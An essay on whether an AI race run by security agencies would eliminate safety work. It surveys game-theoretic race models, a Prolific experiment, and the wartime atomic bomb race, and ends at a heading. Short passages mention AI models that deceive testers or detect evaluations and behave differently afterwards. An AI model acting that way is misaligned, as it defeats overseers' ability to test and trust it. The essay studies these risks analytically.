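# Would an AI race led by security agencies make safety measures impossible?

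## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In writing on AI risk, an "AI race" is a contest in which each side speeds up its work on advanced AI because it fears the other will get there first. The contestants may be states, usually the United States and China, or developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models. They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds people at those tasks. The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Alignment researchers try to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, but their methods are still imperfect.

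The worry that a race would crowd out safety work predates today's models. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to human extinction. A more specific version of the worry concerns security agencies, meaning a state's military, intelligence and other national security bodies, and has three steps. First, states begin to race for superintelligence. Second, the race locks in under security agencies, meaning that it keeps itself going and the parties cannot leave it even when most would prefer to. Third, safety measures disappear because whoever adopts them falls behind. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

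A race between states would start with heads of government and legislatures, who set budgets and decide how far to regulate. The usual explanation for why they would start one is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, if the United States expands its AI programme as insurance against China, China cannot tell this from a bid for dominance and expands its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently. The three authors doubt that the two states are racing now. China, in their reading, does not act in public as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly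 loosened its own controls on chip exports. They fear that talk of a race could start one.

Lock-in under security agencies would change who decides when to release a model. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that one of the government's difficulties was that it does not develop the technology. Companies do, and their executives choose when to release a model. In a centralised project, a single national effort to build superintelligence under government control, a defence minister or project director would set the date, intelligence officers would report how near the rival was, and classification rules would determine who could object. Mitre also says that AGI attracts militaries because it might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a single cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defences.

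The pressure on safety would come further down the chain of command. Suppose the project director learns that a new model sometimes deceives its testers. Three months of work might fix it, but the latest estimate puts the rival two months behind. Those who fear the race expect the director to go ahead without the fix. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same pressure more mildly, as a push to deploy systems before adequate safety testing.

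### Why a race might lock in

One proposed cause is secrecy, because a classified project shuts out the academics, journalists and rival engineers who would otherwise point out its dangers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect such a project to proceed quickly and without public input, which leaves little room for political oversight. Rendall and colleagues also expect secrecy to weaken public debate about the risks. Secrecy might do less to hide the project from a rival government, which could end up understanding it better than the parliament of the country running it. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites and other surveillance would easily spot the data centres the project needs, and that spies could steal much of the rest.

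Exaggerated estimates of the rival are another cause, if the bodies that make them gain from alarm. An agency that reports a fast-moving enemy may receive a larger budget, and outsiders cannot check a secret report. Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They see a similar pattern in current lobbying over AI, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They accept that some of those actors probably believe it. Their evidence is more about technology companies than intelligence services, so it better supports the idea that interested groups exaggerate threats than the role the claim gives to security agencies.

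Past investment also makes it harder to stop. Once a state has built the data centres, hired the staff and promised results, stopping means writing all of that off, and many careers and contracts depend on continuing. The political scientist Florian Rabitz sees a timing problem in regulating new technology generally. Early on, uncertainty and unequal capacities keep states from agreeing on robust rules. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the technology and limit what states can still change. Rendall, who examines the atomic bomb in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), regards relying on nuclear weapons as a recipe for catastrophe in the long run. States keep them anyway, and he and his co-authors observe that because there has been no nuclear war so far, governments behave as if deterrence will always work.

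The belief that defeat is final may matter most, because a state that expects to catch up later can accept coming second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes this passage. The belief has demanding premises. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or sabotage a gradual one, and a way to disable the other side's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,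 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, a strategy that does not depend on winning. But leaders may believe that defeat is final even if it is not, and that belief is enough for a race.

### What safety costs

The safety cost, or safety tax, is the time, money or capability given up to make a system safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat safety as "a tax on capability" because checks on what a model can do and staged releases slow progress as well as lowering the risk. In their model of two competing states, each government either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

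Only some safety measures fit this picture. Holding back a finished model for three months of outside testing delays its release by three months. Training a model to follow instructions reliably costs money, but it also makes a better product, and an army has little use for a system that ignores orders. The benefits of such work may offset most of its cost or even exceed it, and a race gives no reason to skip it. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also mention that haste might cause minor accidents, and that public anger might then stall the state that had hurried. In that case, caution would protect the front-runner's lead over its nearest competitor.

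However, the need to make a system useful only gives developers a reason to improve behaviour that users can see. Rendall and colleagues note that the most capable systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that behaved well in tests but pursued something else afterwards would seem like a good product until it failed. Work to prevent that kind of failure has no early benefit for a racing project, so the project would probably cut it first.

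### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has long distinguished two kinds of race. In one, each side would stop if it were certain that the other had stopped. In the other, it would keep going even then. Abraham and colleagues cover both with one simple model. Two states choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The state that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

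Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this gain exceeds *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. For example, if *A* is 14, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.1, the gain is 4. The shared cost in this example is 2. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff.

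| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 2) | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 9, 9 | 3, 11 |
| State 1 races | 11, 3 | 7, 7 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 11 by racing and 9 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 7 by racing and 3 by holding back. Even perfect inspections would therefore not remove the incentive to race, because a state that knew its rival had stopped would still prefer 11 to 9. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent here because the game ends when somebody builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to be built in any one round.

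If the shared cost rises from 2 to 5 and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side then prefers joint restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

| Trust dilemma (*c* = 5) | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| State 1 races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings 8, less than the 9 from restraint. Against a racing rival, racing is still better, bringing 4 rather than 0. Joint restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one results depends on what each side expects of the other. Assurance can therefore be enough to stop this race, even if it is incomplete. On these payoffs, a state does best to restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will also restrain is above 80 per cent, which is the gain of 4 from racing divided by the loss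 of 5. If the loss were 40, the threshold would drop to 10 per cent. This reasoning underlies Katzke and Futerman's view that verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect and still suffice. They argue that the military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes losing control of it ruinous, so the real situation is a high-stakes trust dilemma.

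*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how large the risk of disaster must be for the game to become a trust dilemma, though for a slightly different choice, between building superintelligence and not building it at all. If disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the risk must exceed 10 per cent; if the two are equal in size, it must exceed 50 per cent. The badness of losing does not affect this threshold, because a state cannot lose if its rival is not building anything. It does affect the threshold in the model of Abraham and colleagues, through *B*, because there somebody builds AGI in any event. Fear of final defeat can therefore wreck an agreement to go slowly but leave an agreement to stop intact, provided that each side can see the other stopping. Aschenbrenner objects to that proviso because he thinks a state could too easily break out of an agreement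 and rush to finish first.

All these payoffs are leaders' estimates, and Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that both governments make the same ones. The causes of lock-in can distort these estimates. An agency that overstates the rival's determination lowers the trust that restraint depends on. Secrecy excludes the people most likely to tell a president that *c* is 5 and not 2. Two states could then race because they believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even though better information would have shown them a way out.

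### Impossible, refused or reduced

People who fear an AI race disagree about what it would mean for safety. The strongest claim is that safety becomes impossible because no safe course is compatible with winning. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes close to this view in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), where he calls racing for capabilities "antithetical to the sort of careful work controllability would require". A single race in which one side devoted resources to safety and still won would refute the claim as a general rule, though superintelligence might still be an exception.

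Leaders might also refuse safety measures that are feasible, which is different from those measures being impossible. Katzke and Futerman show how a rational government might do this. Suppose it believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the government considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control, it will build. Evidence of a refusal would come from records of what leaders knew, what they would have lost by delaying and what they turned down.

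The mildest version of the claim is that a race reduces safety work, which continues but with less time and money than it would have without one. Most of what Rendall and colleagues say about alignment research supports this version. Confirming it requires comparing a racing project with a slower one, or with the same project before the race began. The reduction could still be fatal if the remaining safety work were less than the system required.

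Four questions help to tell these outcomes apart in any actual race:

- How close was it? A front-runner with a long lead can spend part of it on safety. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut corners greatest when the competitors are level, but they also describe a lopsided case in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races on. The lead that leaders believed in may matter more than the real one.
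- What did safety cost? A measure that also made the product work better says little about whether leaders would pay for one that only slowed them down.
- Who decided? It could be a head of government, a security agency, a developer or an engineer with the power to halt a test, and they differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose.
- Did cooperation change the outcome? A treaty that forbids what neither side wanted to build proves little. The telling cases are those in which a state gave up something it would otherwise have kept, and had some means of knowing that its rival had done the same.

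## A mathematical model of the race, and an experiment with people

The payoff tables above give each state only two choices, to race or to restrain. A real project can also choose how careful to be, and that choice may depend on how close the rival seems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models it. A journal version appeared in 2016, and several later models extend the original model.

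### The lead divided by enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and knowledge, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability plus (1 − *s*), so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

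A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the front-runner is ahead by a lead *L*. If the front-runner chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of only about *s* − *L*, so that is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the front-runner's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

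(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *L*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

The front-runner wants as much safety as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *L*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and apply it to any number of teams by taking *L* as the gap between the top two.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Accepting defeat gives it the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting further. With the same lead, an enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent and an enmity of 0.2 lowers it to zero.

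| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lead 0.1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Lead 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Lead 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Safety falls to zero only in the top row. In a dead heat, whatever level one team chooses, the other can win by going slightly lower, and this continues until neither has any safety left to give up. Even slight enmity starts the process. A front-runner with any lead keeps some safety, because enmity is at most 1, so *L*/*e* is at least as large as the lead. The model thus supports the claim that a race makes safety impossible, but only for an exact tie. It gives much more support to the claim that a race reduces safety, sometimes drastically. For example, a front-runner with a lead of 0.1 over a hated rival accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

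The front-runner chooses its level of safety based on the lead it believes it has. If its true lead is 0.2 but its intelligence service reports 0.1, then at an enmity of 0.4 it halves its safety from 0.5 to 0.25. It still wins, but the mistaken report raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk over many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The following figures come from their formulas, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 4.

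| Average chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone knows everything | 23% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the average gap between first and second, from a third of the maximum capability with two teams to a sixth with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

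*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different approach. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

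Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information surprising, because in their model the least informed teams are the safest. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Once capabilities are public, the front-runner and a close runner-up both know the race is close. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, public information is safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, for instance, the risk is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private.

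### Many rounds, and players who imitate success

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team works out its best choice in advance and makes it once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that players compete over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing well. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which strategies spread through a population even when nobody works out the best one.

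Safe players lose some of their payoff in every round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid this loss and advance faster, usually at speed 1.5. In each round the players share a small benefit in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe player may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. It may also be found out in any round and lose that round's benefit. A third type, the conditionally safe player, starts safe and then copies its opponent's previous move.

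When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds determine the outcome. Let *v* be the speed of an unsafe player relative to a safe one, and *p* the chance that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. Two unsafe players finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The players are therefore better off all being safe when (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. If *v* is 1.5, *p* must be above 33 per cent.

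Safe play spreads by imitation only when the risk is much higher. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, while the safe player gets almost nothing. If players meet safe and unsafe opponents equally often, safe play does better on average only when the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78 per cent at a speed *v* of 1.5. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Adding conditionally safe players does not change this. With more than two competitors, the upper threshold rises further because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player who wins.

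If the finish is far away, steady earnings matter more in any single round than the prize. Safe and conditionally safe players then dominate unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of being found out are low. By this reasoning, a belief that superintelligence is near is dangerous in itself, because it makes players behave as if the race were short.

Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk is below 33 per cent, regulation would only hinder useful innovation. That conclusion depends on how they count losses. A setback reduces a player's earnings to zero, and they measure welfare as the players' average earnings. The 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in the model of Roussel and colleagues would be well below the threshold, so unsafe play would count as best for everyone. Few people would accept that if the setback were the loss of human control over AI. Han and colleagues also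 test a version in which the competitors share the damage, and the thresholds stay the same for short races, but they do not count harm to people outside the race. Their account of how unsafe habits spread is therefore more useful here than their advice on when to allow them.

Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the same game on networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe play fell in almost all conditions. This could be relevant to an industry of many firms, but it has little bearing on a contest between two great powers.

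### States that are unsure of each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a state that cuts corners may still come second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add decisiveness, *m*, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose performance is ahead by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)). With a gap of 0.2, the chance is 55 per cent if *m* is 1 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the front-runner's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, so the formula above is a special case of this model.

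Decisive races are usually more dangerous because sacrificing a little safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning. When the outcome depends mostly on luck, sacrificing safety helps little, so both states stay careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and to rise as researchers learn which steps remain. A race could therefore become more dangerous as it nears its end, even if the gap between the rivals and their hostility stay the same.

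Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and riskier above it. When capabilities are public, a weak state may learn that it has no chance and stop cutting corners, or two strong states may learn that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap between rivals with public or private information. For example, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals, while the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public and prompted the United States to speed up its satellite programme. The researchers chose the cases to show how the model works, and four are too few to test it.

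The same researchers consider races between countries with different political systems. If autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a state wait until it understands the technology better. Two states gain knowledge step by step, partly by chance. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy with no risk of disaster. Waiting therefore makes the technology safer, but the rival may win in the meantime.

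In the model, a closer race is sometimes safer. If enmity is high and the state that is behind is still fairly capable, it will gamble on a risky version of the AI because it expects to lose otherwise. As it catches up, it has less reason to gamble, and the overall risk falls. But if enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is weak, the risk rises as the gap closes.

The other result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, there is a much safer equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead of the other. Cutting the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because states would start to deploy versions they had previously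 held back. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help, and that level is lower when enmity is high.

### An experiment with people

These results all follow from assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

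Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. The unsafe step also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

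The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The table shows how often each group played unsafe from the second round onwards, and the average earnings a pair could expect from playing the same way throughout.

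| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always safe | Points each if both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Fernández Domingos and Han's main prediction, registered in advance, was that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the two groups barely differed. The standardised difference was only 0.03 (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 is conventionally small). A second registered prediction, that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices, also failed. Participants had first chosen among six gambles, and those who picked riskier ones did not play unsafe more often.

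The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent did play unsafe more often than the other two, by a small to moderate amount (*d* of 0.34 and 0.32). The evidence for this difference is weak. The researchers added the group after seeing the first results and recruited it months later. It also had a different make-up, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the analyses that accounted for nationality, age and sex.

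The results did not support the registered predictions, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to the opponent's last move. In a model without interactions between the factors, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which allows each pair its own baseline, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed significance.

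The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, has less support. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and caution against reading them as cause and effect.

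The rules of the game partly explain why people played unsafely. If the rival is always safe, a player who takes a single unsafe step wins the race by half a step. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that step carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback but raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Always playing safe was not a stable strategy at any of the three risk levels. But many pairs went well beyond a single unsafe step. At the highest risk, people chose the unsafe step more than half the time, although a pair that always did so could expect to earn about a ninth of what a safe pair earned.

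The players represent states poorly. They risked a few pounds in a task of about 20 minutes and could not talk to each other. Each player decided alone, whereas a government decides through ministers, advisers and agencies that may disagree. Both players saw every move the other made, but no intelligence service can give a state such a complete view of its rival. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster might hurt the loser of a real race just as much. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

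The result most likely to apply elsewhere is that people tend to answer an unsafe move with another. People also copy their opponents in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the finding does not depend on the details of this game. But this evidence is about individuals, and governments may be slower to respond or more suspicious.

### Four assumptions

The model assumes that there is a single winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In many real races, both sides run dangerous tests along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests contribute to the risk, both sides chose less safety, because each bore the full burden of its own care but received only part of the benefit. A state that comes second may also still get the technology a few years later, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, which makes losing less terrible and lowers enmity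 as the model defines it. These assumptions can therefore make a race look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

The model also assumes that safety work only slows a project down, although some of it also improves the product. If the first half of full safety didn't slow a team at all, the team would gain nothing by dropping below a safety level of 0.5, so a tied race would carry a 50 per cent chance of disaster instead of 100. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leading team could maintain a safety level of 0.7, and the risk would fall from 80 to 30 per cent. No other change to the model helps as much in a close race between bitter rivals, but this one helps only if the safety work that doesn't slow the team also prevents the disaster.

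The models also treat enmity as fixed, although agreements can change how bad a defeat would be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a pledge by AI companies to give away much of any enormous profit. The pledge reduces both the prize for winning and the loss from a rival's victory. Suppose that enmity is 1, that the companies pledge 60 per cent of the prize, and that they consider the donations half as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls in effect to 0.57, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster drops from 80 to 65 per cent. States could make a similar promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but the winner might be too powerful for anyone to enforce it, a problem Bova and colleagues also mention for companies. Enmity can also rise during a race, for example if leaders describe the rival as a mortal threat to win funding.

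Finally, the basic model leaves out bargaining. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is best read as describing a race in which nobody negotiates, and they suggest agreements as a way out of the most dangerous races.

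### Predictions for real races

The models' predictions can be checked against historical records, even though historians cannot place enmity or safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The models predict that leaders will take more care when they believe they are well ahead. The best test is what a project does after learning that its rival is much further behind than it had feared. If its choices depended on its lead, it should slow down or add tests. If it carries on as before, something else was driving those choices, such as sunk costs, careers or a new purpose for the weapon. That would support the idea of lock-in and count against these models, in which competitors always respond to the state of the race as they see it.

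Even in a close race, safety measures that barely slow a project or that improve its product are likely to survive, while those that only cause delay are likely to be dropped first. If leaders dropped both kinds equally readily, the explanation would more likely be secrecy, carelessness or habit than competition.

Corner-cutting should increase as the remaining steps become clear and victory depends less on luck. It should also be worse between enemies than between allies working on the same technology. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the rivals are level, but Stafford and colleagues expect that in a bitter race it may be greatest when a capable state is one step behind. If such a state caught up and then became more careful, that would favour Stafford and colleagues' view.

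If governments behave like the participants in the experiment, we should also find that each side responds to the other's unsafe steps with similar steps, and to restraint with restraint, provided that each can see what the other has done.

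## The Manhattan Project and the missile gap: racing a rival who was behind

Twice in the twentieth century, the United States rushed to build a weapon because its leaders feared that an enemy would get it first, and later learned that the enemy was far behind. The first weapon was the atomic bomb, built by the wartime Manhattan Project, which some writers now propose as a model for building superintelligence. The second was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. In both cases, records show roughly when people learned that the enemy was behind and what they did next.

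### Fear of a German bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon realised that it might power a bomb and assumed that their German colleagues had too. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in August 1939. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best answer was to threaten Germany with another. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the American work still made little progress under a badly run committee until British scientists pressed their results on Washington.

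American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, the Americans should expect German atomic bombs in 1943, a year before their own first bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but self-serving, since it supported the faster programme that Compton wanted.

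In the same month, the German leadership decided against a crash programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and labour. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Germany could probably have done more, although many of its best scientists had fled the Nazis. Ord notes that it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, and that its physicists got a promising result from a prototype reactor three months before the Americans did.

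Better information might have made this race either safer or more dangerous. Ord thinks that some American scientists would have stopped work if they had known of the German decision, but that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known about the American one. Ignorance also carried risks. In 1943 several leading Allied scientists began theoretical work on a weapon that would poison food supplies with radioactive material from a reactor, because they feared that Germany might use one. They stopped when further analysis made such an attack seem unlikely.

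### How the correction arrived

British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that as long as the conclusion might be wrong, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

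Stronger evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, papers and researchers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of papers that, according to HistoryNet, included correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling the evidence irrefutable and adding that he had found it eight months before the first American test. Wellerstein describes him as less certain at the time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies captured the remaining German scientists and equipment in spring 1945.

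By then the project had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if Japan became the target. The deadline also changed, from beating Germany to finishing before the war ended. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay written some forty years later, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

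Rotblat had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American one. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Most of the colleagues who had shared his motive told him they were curious to see whether the theory would work. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these colleagues were a minority, and that most scientists at the laboratory were content to let others decide how to use their work.

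When James Chadwick, a senior British colleague, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief showed him a dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. The conversations it reported were easily shown to be invented, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. The agreed explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) repeats a stronger version, in which officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he talked, but Rotblat himself mentions no such threat.

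### Could the bomb ignite the air?

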